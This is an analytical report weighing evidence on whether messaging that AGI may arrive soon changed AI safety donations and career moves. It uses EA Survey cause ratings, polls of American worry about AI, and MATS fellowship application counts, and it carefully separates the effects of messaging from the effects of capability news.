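# Evidence on whether short-timeline messaging changed AI safety donations and career choices

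## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

AI safety is work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through technical research and policy. Many of the people who do or fund this work think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may be only years away. They call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Charities, career advisers and researchers have published short timelines together with requests for donations and calls to change jobs. It is hard to tell whether these statements changed how much people gave or what work they chose, because AI was improving quickly over the same years, and that progress also gave people reasons to donate or change jobs.

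### Where the money and the people come from

Most of the money has come from one organisation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends mainly the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform for public grant proposals, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is next with $60 million. Adding up the entries gives Coefficient roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the about $1.85 billion that the listed funders may give in 2026. Some entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders grant through one another, but the funding is clearly concentrated. Total donations can therefore rise sharply because a few people change their minds, even if the thousands of smaller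 donors who read the same appeals do nothing different.

Newcomers often start with a course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2022. BlueDot also offers career transition grants, which Manifund lists as generally starting at $20,000 and going up to $200,000. Some newcomers go on to a research fellowship such as MATS, based in Berkeley and London. Others go straight to the job board or one-to-one advisers of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The field is small: *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, though several commenters thought this too low.

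A forecast date can matter to a donor because money takes time to become staff and finished research, which must happen before the thing it is meant to influence arrives. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, gives shorter timelines as the first reason for giving more and deciding faster. Her second reason is that many new donors may be coming, and organisations that grow now will be able to use their money well. She also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AGI is a long way off. She attributes her own shorter timelines largely to progress in AI capabilities, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of the tools. She does not list appeals from other people, so even where a forecast date helped to move a donor, it does not follow that anyone's message did.

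The expected date of AGI affects whether a job-seeker should train first or start work at once. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* supposes that AGI might come in three to five years and that unusually good opportunities would continue for one to ten years after that, which leaves four to fifteen years to plan for. Over such a period, it advises, spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. If a person's work will count for *H* years, starting now yields *H* years of work, while training for a year first yields 1.3 × (*H* − 1), which is greater only if *H* is more than about 4.3. With fifteen years, training first yields the equivalent of 18.2 years of work instead of 15, but with four years it yields 3.9 instead of 4, and with three it yields 2.6 instead of 3. Someone who believed a forecast of two or three years, and expected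 little chance to help afterwards, would therefore have a real reason to skip a master's degree. This calculation treats every year as equally valuable, but 80,000 Hours expects the most pivotal moments to come when very powerful systems are first in use, which would favour being well prepared by then.

### Messages and news

In this report, short-timeline messaging means public statements, appeals or advice saying that AGI may arrive within about ten years, addressed to people who might give or change jobs. The same guide from 80,000 Hours is an example. It calls the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 "high enough to act on" and tells readers to apply for jobs, start a fellowship, or donate if they cannot change career. It describes the AGI that might arrive around 2028 as AI agents that surpass humans at coding and reasoning, have expert knowledge in every domain,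 and can complete projects of several weeks on a computer.

Messages of this kind change over time. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. After January 2026 the organisation changed the wording to "within the next decade" and added a footnote saying it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Both wordings fall under the definition, but the first is a stronger message, and a study that treats them as the same will not account for that difference.

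Capability news means releases, demonstrations and test results that show what AI systems can do, whoever reports them. The obvious example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described a model that could answer follow-up questions and admit its mistakes, explained how human trainers had ranked its answers to improve it, and listed its faults, starting with answers that sound plausible but are wrong. The post gave no date for AGI. OpenAI asked readers for feedback, with a chance to win credits for its services, but did not ask them to donate or change jobs. It also did not present the release as a major announcement. According to a press account quoted on Simon Willison's blog, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000; it reached a million users in five days.

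Short-timeline messaging and capability news differ in content and audience, not in persuasive power. A person who spent an evening with ChatGPT, decided that AGI was close and resigned the next morning left her job because of capability news, even if no essay could have moved her as far. The distinction is harder to draw when a message relies on capability news, as most do. 80,000 Hours supports its case for AGI by 2030 partly by noting that, by the end of 2024, leading models matched human experts on benchmark coding and research engineering tasks of under two hours. A reader convinced by that passage has taken in a test result, a date and a request together. The effect of the messaging is then whatever the date and the request added to facts the reader might well have come across anyway.

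### Four stages

An effect could show up at any of four stages:

1. Belief about dates. A reader who expected AGI in 2045 now expects it in 2032.
2. Concern or stated intention. She is more worried than she was, or tells a survey that she would consider a job in AI safety.
3. An application or a pledge.
4. A completed job change or a payment.

Evidence of an effect at one stage does not establish an effect at the next, and research on other subjects gives a fair idea of how much an effect can shrink between stages. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 randomised experiments, chosen because the treatment had strengthened participants' intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. Leaving a career is much harder than most things psychologists can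 ask of volunteers, so the drop from intention to behaviour is probably at least as large there.

The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message raised people's willingness to share climate information the most. But when participants could earn real trees by doing a tedious task, none of the messages raised the number of trees, and about half lowered it. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) reports that an appeal to work together made people more willing to post about the climate but less inclined to plant trees, and did not significantly raise their belief in climate change. Short-timeline messages are more like gloomy climate messages than cheerful ones. The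 climate results show that a worried answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone will do anything more demanding, but they don't show that short-timeline messages fail in the same way.

Researchers themselves confuse the stages. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) object that a study of nearly 8,000 people claimed in its title that certain interventions "motivate action" but measured only what people intended to do.

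Moving from the third stage to the fourth depends on an employer or funder, who may have a fixed number of places. The first round of grantmaking.ai, a small fund housed under Manifund, drew 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects. If an essay had doubled the applications, the fund would still have paid out $1 million. It might have chosen better projects, but a count of grants would not show that improvement.

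An increase in applications to work in AI safety also doesn't show that more people believe in short timelines, because people have other reasons to apply. For example, 80,000 Hours tells readers that AI is among the hottest topics in the world and that many of the positions pay well.

### The same people, with and without the message

The effect of a message is the difference between what a group of people did after receiving it and what they would have done over the same period without it. Nobody can directly observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, and it is tempting to substitute what the group did the previous year.

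Suppose a newsletter has 10,000 readers, 100 of whom applied for AI safety jobs last year. In January, the editor publishes an appeal saying that AGI may be five years away. An AI company releases a startling new model the same month. By December, 180 readers have applied, 80 more than last year. The appeal's effect is the difference between 180 and the number of readers who would have applied if the model had been released but the appeal had not been published, and that second number isn't recorded anywhere.

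| Applied last year | Applied this year | Would have applied this year without the appeal | Growth | Effect of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 100 | +80 | +80 |
| 100 | 180 | 160 | +80 | +20 |
| 100 | 180 | 200 | +80 | −20 |

The editor sees the same growth in every row. Growth equals the effect of the message plus the change that would have happened anyway, so treating growth as the effect assumes that the second term is zero. That is a poor assumption in a field where the product improves every few months. In the last row, the appeal put people off, but the new model attracted more people than the appeal lost. An organisation that reported rising applications as proof of its impact would be wrong in that case.

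The editor could have estimated the missing number by sending the appeal to a random 5,000 of her 10,000 readers. Both halves would have heard about the new model, but only one would have received the appeal. If 90 people in that half applied and 80 in the other, the appeal produced about 10 extra applications, and sending it to the whole list would have produced about 20. With numbers this small, though, chance could make these estimates considerably too high or too low.

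In an experiment described in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postal codes either to Facebook videos for Save the Children or to no campaign, then compared donations by postal code. The videos increased giving to the charity during the campaign and for five weeks afterwards. The researchers also found that clicks on the videos, the figure most online campaigns would have reported, could be a poor guide to donations.

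"Without the message" can mean two things, though, and they call for different evidence. It can mean without this particular article, for a reader who has already seen a dozen like it, or without any short-timeline messaging, in a world where nobody had told donors or graduates that AGI might be near. The effect of one article could be tiny while the effect of all the messaging is large, because the earlier articles had already persuaded the reader. Randomly withholding one email measures the first effect, but nobody can withhold all short-timeline messaging from a random half of the world to measure the second.

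### More, sooner, or from somewhere else

If a message raises donations or applications, the increase could be money or work that would otherwise never have gone to a good cause. It could also be money or people that would have come to AI safety anyway, but later. Or it could be diverted from another use, as when a donor moves her yearly gift from malaria nets to AI safety.

In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) looked for all of these in data that covered many charities over time. Major fundraising appeals raised donations to the charity that made the appeal, with no later fall to offset the increase. Donations to other charities also rose, but this was giving brought forward, and lower giving later offset it. A study that ended too soon would have counted that rise as new giving. In the German experiment, by contrast, some of the money that went to Save the Children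 came at the expense of similar charities and projects. Figures on AI safety alone therefore can't separate new money from early or diverted money, because a study has to follow donations after the appeal to identify money given early and include other causes to identify money diverted from them.

Persuading donors to give sooner can be as valuable as persuading them to give more. Suppose a donor who planned to give $1 million in 2033 reads that time is short and gives it in 2027 instead. If AGI arrives in 2030, the gift is as good as new money, because in 2033 it would have come too late. If AGI arrives in 2045, the field has received the same $1 million six years earlier and won't have it in 2033. The value of the effect therefore depends on whether the message was true, which donation records can't show.

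Diversion takes people or money away from other causes. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, it said that it would do little or no research into careers in other areas and that these would be more neglected as a result. A biosecurity researcher who retrains for AI safety on its advice increases the number of people in AI safety but leaves biosecurity with one fewer. More funding for AI does not always mean less for other causes. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year as its grants for AI, though the other two causes might have received even more if AI had seemed less urgent.

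### Effects in the wrong direction

Short-timeline messaging could also reduce donations and moves into AI safety work. Someone who thinks ordinary life will end in five years may despair and do nothing; 80,000 Hours warns readers that confronting existential stakes every day can be overwhelming. Someone else may see the date as a sales technique and trust the next appeal less, especially if she remembers an earlier date that forecasters have since pushed back. A third person may believe the message but decide to save money rather than donate, because she expects her job to be among the first lost to AI.

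A short timeline can even be a reasonable argument for waiting. 80,000 Hours suggests that people should probably postpone projects that advanced AI could help them do better in five to ten years, and tells readers they will have far more leverage once they can direct hundreds of digital workers. A donor could easily take this as a reason to delay work on AI risk, although 80,000 Hours does not mean it as one.

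These reactions can occur in the same audience. If an appeal leads fifty readers to apply and another fifty to drop their plans to apply, the number of applications will not change, and anyone who looks only at the total will conclude that the appeal had no effect.

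## Surveys of cause priority among effective altruists

The EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement, is the longest record of what potential AI safety donors and staff care about. Rethink Charity ran the earlier waves, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had analysed them, then took over. Respondents say how much of the movement's resources should go to each of about a dozen causes. Their answers measure how much they care about each cause, not whether they donate to it or work on it.

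### How the survey works

EA Survey respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). A 4 means "near-top priority", and people can give a 5 to more than one cause. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the comparable series begins in 2015 because the 2014 questionnaire offered only two answers per cause. There was no survey in 2016. The list of causes has changed several times, but AI has always been on it. Elsey and Moss note in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that the 2015 and 2017 surveys worded some of the answers slightly differently.

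The organisers recruit respondents through the movement's own channels. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 23% of the 2,056 respondents in 2020 came from 80,000 Hours, 20% from the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and 15% from local groups. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to check the sample against, and people from different channels have different priorities. Of those who came from the EA Forum, 57% rated a long-term cause, a group that includes AI risk, at least as highly as any other, compared with 25% of the 37 who came from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The average could therefore change between surveys because one channel promoted the survey more than before. Another difficulty is that 80,000 Hours, the largest source of respondents in 2020, has since become a prominent publisher of short timelines.

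The order of the causes can reverse when the sample and the question change. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* asked about 250 people, each active for more than five hours a week in some EA cause, how promising they found different causes. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected in the comments that AI risk and biosecurity came first among the more than 500 employees of EA organisations in his own data. Both surveys reached committed members, but Moss had asked about resources and the other survey about promise. People can find a small, undeveloped cause promising without wanting to give it the most money. Comparisons between years are safer within the EA Survey, which has kept nearly the same question.

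### Before and after ChatGPT

The table gives the share of respondents who rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, because an average on a five-point scale is hard to picture. Where a wave's written results don't allow this, the table gives AI risk's rank instead.

| Wave | People rating causes | Timing relative to ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | Result for AI risk | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
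| 2017 | About 1,470 | Five years before | About 45% top or near-top | McCormick |
| 2019 | 2,033 | Three years before | 44–49% top or near-top | Rethink Charity |
| 2020 | Up to 2,056 | Two years before (13 November 2020 to 3 January 2021) | Second-highest average, level with research on choosing causes | Rethink Priorities |
| 2022 | 2,964–3,143 per cause | During the release (November to December 2022) | Among the two highest averages, with global poverty | Elsey and Moss |
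| 2024 | About 1,850 | Two years after (call for responses on 9 December 2024) | About 70% top or near-top | Ballan |

For 2017, McCormick reports a share for AI risk of 62.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% everywhere else. The Bay Area made up under 4% of the sample, so the overall share was about 45%. For 2019, Rethink Charity gives one range for several causes together, which puts AI risk between 44% and 49%. In the 2018 wave, about 2,450 people rated causes, and the share for AI risk was between 31% and 48%, which is consistent with the other two years. The average rating was between 3 and 4 in 2018 and had reached just under 4 by 2024.

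Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*, which summarises the 2024 results, reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose average rating has risen steadily since they were added to the survey. Most others rose until about 2020, and several, including climate change and mental health, then fell to their lowest ratings yet. Support for AI risk rose a little less steadily when measured by the share of respondents giving each rating. McCormick found that the proportion who wanted no resources for AI dropped from about 16% in the 2014 and 2015 surveys to about 6% in 2017. The share giving it a top or near-top rating then hardly changed between 2017 and 2019. Nearly all of that share's rise, 21 to 26 percentage points, came in the following five years.

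Elsey and Moss describe a steady increase in the average rating of AI risk from 2019 to 2022, and by the end of 2022 it was level with global poverty at the top. If the share of respondents prioritizing AI risk grew evenly from 2019 to 2024, about three fifths of the growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The published results show no sign of a sharp break at that point, and the simplest description is that an earlier trend continued.

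The survey would be poor at detecting a break, though. Only one wave came wholly after the release, and one point can't distinguish a trend that continued at its old pace from a jump in 2023 followed by no further change. The scale also stops at 5, so anyone who gave AI risk a 5 in 2020 couldn't report greater concern later. With 70% of respondents already choosing one of the top two answers, there was little room for a surge to show.

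The 2022 wave was open on the day ChatGPT was released, so its organisers could in principle compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. Early respondents tend to be more engaged. Rethink Priorities found that in 2020, the first 25% of respondents from each channel rated their own engagement at 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 3.4 for the rest. But the two groups gave long-term causes nearly the same average rating, so the comparison might be fair enough to be worth making. It would capture only the first few weeks of reaction to ChatGPT, before most people had time to reconsider their views.

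Animal welfare's rating also rose between 2022 and 2024, without a major product launch or an announcement that factory farming would be decided by 2030. A cause's rating in this survey can therefore rise without major news or a deadline. AI risk's rating may have risen for different reasons, but the increase alone does not show that it had a dramatic cause.

It is also less certain than it looks when other causes peaked. Elsey and Moss found that the priority given to nuclear security and biosecurity rose considerably between 2020 and 2022, and suggested the war in Ukraine and the pandemic as possible reasons. Nuclear security, at least, therefore probably peaked in 2022 rather than 2020. If so, it fell during the same two years in which AI models became famous, and AI may have risen in rank partly because other causes fell.

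Questions about how to divide resources suggest a less dramatic change after ChatGPT. In a supplementary survey in December 2023 and January 2024, Elsey and Moss asked about 600 people to divide the movement's resources by percentage. A year after ChatGPT, respondents still gave more on average to global health and development (29.7%) than to AI risk (23.2%), with 16.0% going to other existential risks. The 2024 wave asked for a similar division with broader categories, and Ballan reports averages of 35.0% for long-term causes and 36.6% for near-term human ones. The long-term share is lower than the 39.2% that AI and other existential risks together received a year earlier, but this probably doesn't reflect a move away from AI, because the categories and samples differ and the 2024 averages add up to about 106%. The results don't suggest a large shift towards AI either.

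The survey also ends too early to measure any effect of the 2025 and 2026 appeals on people's priorities. The 2024 wave opened before 80,000 Hours announced its shift towards AGI in 2025, and a reader commenting on Ballan's summary asks why there was no 2025 survey.

### Changing cause was already common

In 2019, Rethink Charity asked people whether their top cause had changed since they became involved in EA. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said it had. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and a majority now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. AI risk was the most common new priority among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, though most of them had switched to other causes.

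These people had been in the movement for about 3.4 years on average, so very roughly one member in eight changed cause each year. These changes came before ChatGPT and before most of the public talk of AGI by 2030. If an organisation polled its readers today and found that 40% had changed cause since joining, that would be ordinary turnover. The figure would have to be well above 40% before the organisation could credit an essay with the change. People may misremember what they used to care about, but a poll taken now would have the same weakness.

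The best evidence that individuals changed their priorities, rather than just that averages shifted, is older still. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched the answers of 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Over the two years, 36 people raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level, a difference too large to be chance. Global poverty lost support, with 17 people dropping it from their top two answers and 9 adding it.

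So people in the movement did change their minds in favour of AI, five years before ChatGPT. It is unclear what persuaded them, because AI was advancing in those years and the movement was already arguing about it. Hurford and Barnett also found that people who had joined by 2013 rated AI higher than later arrivals did, and thought that exposure to the movement's ideas probably won people over with time. If that is right, some of the people who came to favour AI each year in the 2020s would have done so anyway through longer exposure. The 184 respondents had also all stayed for two years and answered twice, so they don't include people who found the talk of AI off-putting and left.

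### A rising average without changed minds

The later waves sampled different groups of people, so the average rating of AI can rise even if no individual's rating has changed. This can happen if people who care little about AI leave, people who care a lot about it join, or the most committed members, who favour AI, make up more of the sample.

The third has a published test, at least up to 2022. Highly engaged members rate AI risk higher than others do, and in the comments on Elsey and Moss's report, Moss puts their share of respondents at 44% in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Even if highly engaged members were 40 percentage points more likely than others to call AI a top or near-top priority, which would be a very large gap, their 11-point growth would raise the overall share by only 4.4 points (0.11 × 40). Moss also points out that support for AI rose within both groups. The growing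 share of highly engaged members therefore explains a small part of the rise before ChatGPT.

It is less clear why more engaged respondents tend to favour AI. Spending time in the movement may persuade people that AI matters, or people who already think so may find more to do there. One commenter on the 2022 results argued that the engagement measure is biased because it depends largely on working in EA organisations, so someone who works elsewhere and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities would score as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but added that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned further towards long-term causes than those who had not.

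Departures are the bigger problem after 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's largest funders, collapsed in November 2022. The 2022 survey opened and OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so comparing the movement before and after mixes the effects of the collapse with those of ChatGPT's release. The number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 in the 2022 survey to about 1,850 in the 2024 survey, a drop of nearly 40%.

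A loss on that scale could produce the whole remaining rise if the people who stopped answering were noticeably less likely to prioritise AI risk than those who stayed. Suppose that 60% of 3,000 respondents in 2022, or 1,800 people, called AI risk a top or near-top priority, as they would have if growth had been even. Then 1,150 people stop answering, of whom 505, or 44%, belong to that group. That leaves 1,295 of the remaining 1,850 prioritising AI risk, so the share rises to 70% without anyone joining or changing their answer.

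The evidence is thin, but it suggests that people who left effective altruism were less interested in AI than those who stayed. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, Moss reports that among people dissatisfied with EA, 22% named its choice of causes as a reason and 16% named too much focus on AI or other long-term risks. People with those complaints are more likely than others to drift away. But much of FTX's giving had gone to long-term causes, so its disgrace could have driven out some of AI's supporters as well. The sample may also have shrunk because people tired of the questionnaire, rather than because they left the movement. Rethink Priorities found that in 2020, the respondents who didn't want an invitation to the next survey were less engaged and somewhat less likely to favour long-term causes (46%, against 53% of those happy to take any further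 survey). This suggests that survey fatigue also leaves a sample more interested in AI.

New recruits are harder to assess. In 2017, newcomers cared less about AI than veterans did. Elsey and Moss found that by 2022, recent arrivals gave slightly higher ratings to almost every cause except animal welfare. Someone who joined the movement in 2023 because ChatGPT frightened her would raise the average rating for AI without having changed her mind since joining. If a short-timeline essay had recruited her, the message would have had an effect, but a study that looked only for converts among existing members would miss it.

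Rethink Priorities could help show why the average rose by matching the responses of people who took both the 2022 and 2024 surveys, as was done for 2015 and 2017. If these people's ratings of AI rose as fast as the overall average, people leaving and joining would explain little of the increase.

### No question about dates

The published results on cause priority from 2017 to 2024 include no question about when respondents expect AGI or why they changed their ratings. The 2019 question on switching covered only which cause people had left. Since 2022 the survey has included eight statements of belief for respondents to agree or disagree with, but none is about AI timelines.

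People who think the very long-term future matters most, or who are comfortable with long shots, tend to rate AI risk higher. According to Ballan, average agreement with the survey's statements of these views changed little between 2022 and 2024, while the rating of AI risk went up. The extra support for AI therefore doesn't seem to come from more people accepting the philosophy that used to lead to it. A growing belief that AGI is close would fit this pattern, because someone who expects trouble within ten years doesn't need a theory about distant generations to worry about it. Experience of better AI systems would also fit, as would the departure of people who had never liked AI as a cause. If each wave of the survey had asked when respondents expected AGI, one could at least check whether those who came to expect AGI sooner also raised their ratings.

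### The American public

Rethink Priorities also asks ordinary Americans how much they worry about AI's effects on their lives and on society. They saw the news about AI capabilities, but few read appeals to donate to AI safety or retrain for it. Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023, in June 2023, and in two waves of a large survey called Pulse, which ran from July to September 2024 and from February to April 2025. The last wave had about 5,600 respondents, and the researchers weighted the Pulse results to match the adult population.

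Americans' worry about AI rose slightly. Rethink Priorities measures the change as the chance that a random respondent to the later survey is more worried than a random respondent to the earlier one, so 50% means no change. For early 2025, that chance was 59% compared with April 2023, 57% compared with June 2023, and only 51% compared with summer 2024. Most of the increase therefore came between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and worry barely changed over the next half-year, although AI companies kept releasing better models. In early 2025, a majority of Americans still worried about AI "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later that year to see whether worry had levelled off.

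Americans and effective altruists both became more concerned about AI in roughly the two years after ChatGPT's release. The public had little exposure to the movement's appeals, so the rise among effective altruists isn't in itself evidence that the appeals worked. Comparing the two series can't show how large the appeals' effect was. The public series measures worry about AI in daily life, while the other measures views on where the movement should spend its resources. The public series also has no data from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether Americans' worry was already growing, as the movement's was.

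The public had also been exposed to some campaigning. The June 2023 reading comes from a survey about a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. In it, prominent scientists and AI executives had just said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not give a date for AGI or ask for money. Americans were slightly more worried in June than in April, but there had also been plenty of news about AI itself between the two surveys.

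## Applications to fellowships and the number of people in the field

Filling in a fellowship application takes more effort than rating a cause on a questionnaire, so a rise in applications is better evidence that people are thinking of changing careers. In the MATS research fellowship, fellows spend about three months on AI safety research under an experienced mentor. About 94 people applied for summer 2022 and about 2,200 for summer 2026. In that time MATS also added mentors and shortened its application form, and it may have changed what it counts as an application. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how many more people wanted to work in AI safety, and even weaker evidence of their reasons.

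### MATS applications by intake

In their own reviews of the programme, MATS staff reported 461 applicants for summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*) and 429 for winter 2023-24 (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). The summer 2022 figure of about 94 is an estimate based on that summer's 31 fellows and 33% acceptance rate. The counts from 2024 onwards come from *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned page in a set of analyses that MATS (2026) generated in May. The dates come from announcements by MATS, which was called SERI MATS in 2023, and by its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd.

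| Intake (cohort) | Application window | Applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | — | About 94 | — |
| Summer 2023 | 8 April to 7 May 2023 | 461 | About +390% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Announced 21 October 2023 | 429 | — |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | — | 1,184 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | Announced 21 September 2024 | 878 | +105% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 19 March to 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
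| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | — | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |
| Autumn 2026 (11.0) | 12 May to 7 June 2026 | — | — |
| Winter 2027 | Closed 6 September 2026 | — | — |

Dashes mark missing figures, and winter 2022–23 is left out because its figures are also missing. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the official page for that intake, does not give the number of applications.

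Each winter intake drew fewer applicants than the summer intake before it, so growth should be measured between intakes in the same season. Measured this way, applications grew fastest between 2022 and 2024. They grew least for summer 2025, although a widely read short-timeline scenario came out while applications for that intake were open.

The unsigned page should be read with some caution. According to its commentary, applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, with more bachelor's graduates and fewer people at doctoral level. But in its table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35% between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The summer 2026 shares add up to only 75%, so a quarter of applicants are missing from the breakdown. The totals look more reliable. Seven people had two entries each for summer 2026, and subtracting the duplicates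 from 2,210 gives 2,203, the figure MATS uses elsewhere. MATS also accepted about 7% of the 1,454 completed applications in summer 2025, or about 102 people, which fits the roughly 100 fellows it took. Exact figures would still need to be confirmed with MATS.

### Applications started and applications finished

Kidd (2025) wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* in September that applications to MATS had been rising by 70% a year. The latest summer count had risen by only 23%. The higher figure may reflect growth over a longer period, since applications rose from 461 in summer 2023 to 1,454 in summer 2025, or about 78% a year. Most of that growth came in the first year, so an average of 70% or 80% overstates recent growth.

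Kidd may also have counted applications that people started but did not finish, though he did not specify. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants but about 7% of those who completed every stage. If the roughly 102 people it accepted were 4.3% of those who started, about 2,400 people started. Both percentages are rounded, so the true number could be about 200 higher or lower. Without first-stage counts for earlier years, nobody can calculate how fast started applications were growing.

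The difference between started and finished applications matters most for summer 2026, when MATS reviewed everyone centrally. Before that, each mentor's group had mostly reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 people at the first stage, of whom 804 reached the stage where they could apply to particular mentors. The 2,210 in the table therefore seems to be the number of first-stage forms, while the 1,454 for 2025 seems to be the number of people who finished every stage. Comparing those two numbers gives growth of 52%, but comparing 2,203 with the roughly 2,400 people who started applications in 2025 gives no growth or a slight fall.

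MATS lists both figures as "completed applications", so it may have used a consistent definition that its page doesn't explain. It could settle this by publishing the number of first-stage forms it received in spring 2025. Until then, the 52% rise is weak evidence that interest in AI safety grew at all between the two summers.

The timing of application deadlines also complicates the comparison. The deadlines for summer 2025 and summer 2026 were only nine months apart. MATS had three deadlines in 2026, in January, June and September, so applicants who might once have waited for the next summer could apply sooner. A third intake could raise the number of applications in a year without bringing in anyone new, or it could spread the same people over three rounds, with fewer in each.

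Applications to BlueDot Impact's courses seem to have grown much faster. Kidd relayed Josh Landes's figure that the application rate was rising 4.7-fold a year. A beginner's course requires far less commitment than three months of full-time research, so new interest would probably show up there first. But the figure is second-hand and lacks the underlying counts and dates. At that pace 1,000 applications would become about 22,000 in two years, so it probably describes a short burst. More courses or more advertising could explain such a burst as easily as growing worry about AI.

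Yearly counts from other training programmes, such as SPAR, ARENA, ERA and GovAI, would help show whether MATS grew with the whole field or drew applicants away from its rivals. But adding up the programmes' totals wouldn't give the number of interested people, because one person can apply to several. A fellow in the winter 2023–24 intake told MATS that their alternative would have been the Astra Fellowship, which another Berkeley organisation was running at the same time.

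### Other reasons for more applications

Even a reliable count of applicants would not separate the effect of messages about AGI from the effects of changes at MATS. The programme had 7 mentors in summer 2022, 15 in summer 2023 and about 100 by 2026, and each new mentor attracts people who want to work with that researcher or on that subject. MATS originally concentrated on technical research, but by summer 2026 applicants could also choose policy, technical governance or computing infrastructure. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 chose the empirical research track, often along with others. So at most 520 people, or 24%, applied only to the newer subjects, and the true number is lower because some of the 520 chose theory, which MATS had offered for years.

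The increase in places at MATS can't account for all the growth in applications. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of places roughly doubled, from 60 to about 120, while applications rose almost fivefold. An applicant's chance of an offer fell from about 15% to under 6%. If people had applied only because MATS had more room, the lower odds should have discouraged some of them.

A fellowship can offer more places because its managers or funders expect AGI soon. In 2023, MATS said that careful, slower research makes more sense if AGI is far off, and that growing the field quickly is risky. It thought its own goals had become more important as timelines shortened, though its managers had not changed their forecasts much. Expanding a fellowship for this reason may increase the number of applicants even if none of them has read a forecast.

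MATS has also advertised more widely. For summer 2023, it used a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. While applications were still open, MATS had not seen a "massive influx" from these sources. It had also aimed more of its advertising at student AI safety groups, which were growing. By June 2026, it was recruiting through a mathematics mailing list, where MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) advertised a $5,000 monthly stipend, plus housing and meals.

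Some of this advertising was short-timeline messaging too. MATS sponsored the podcast The Cognitive Revolution to promote its summer 2026 intake. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode that the host said was not part of the sponsorship, Kidd gave 2033 as a reasonable middle estimate for AGI, with perhaps a 20% chance by 2028. The listeners already followed AI closely, and the host encouraged those interested to apply by 18 January. MATS gave listeners their own link, so it could count those who clicked it and then applied, but that count would include people who had planned to apply anyway.

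According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, said they had applied to an earlier cohort. Rejected candidates who reapply can raise the total without any new interest. If 1,000 new people apply every round and a quarter of each round's applicants come back for the next, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,250 and then levels off at about 1,333. Repeat applications can thus cause a one-time increase of about a third, but they can't explain a fivefold increase. The 1,633 first-time applicants of summer 2026 were still 3.5 times as many as all the applicants of summer 2023.

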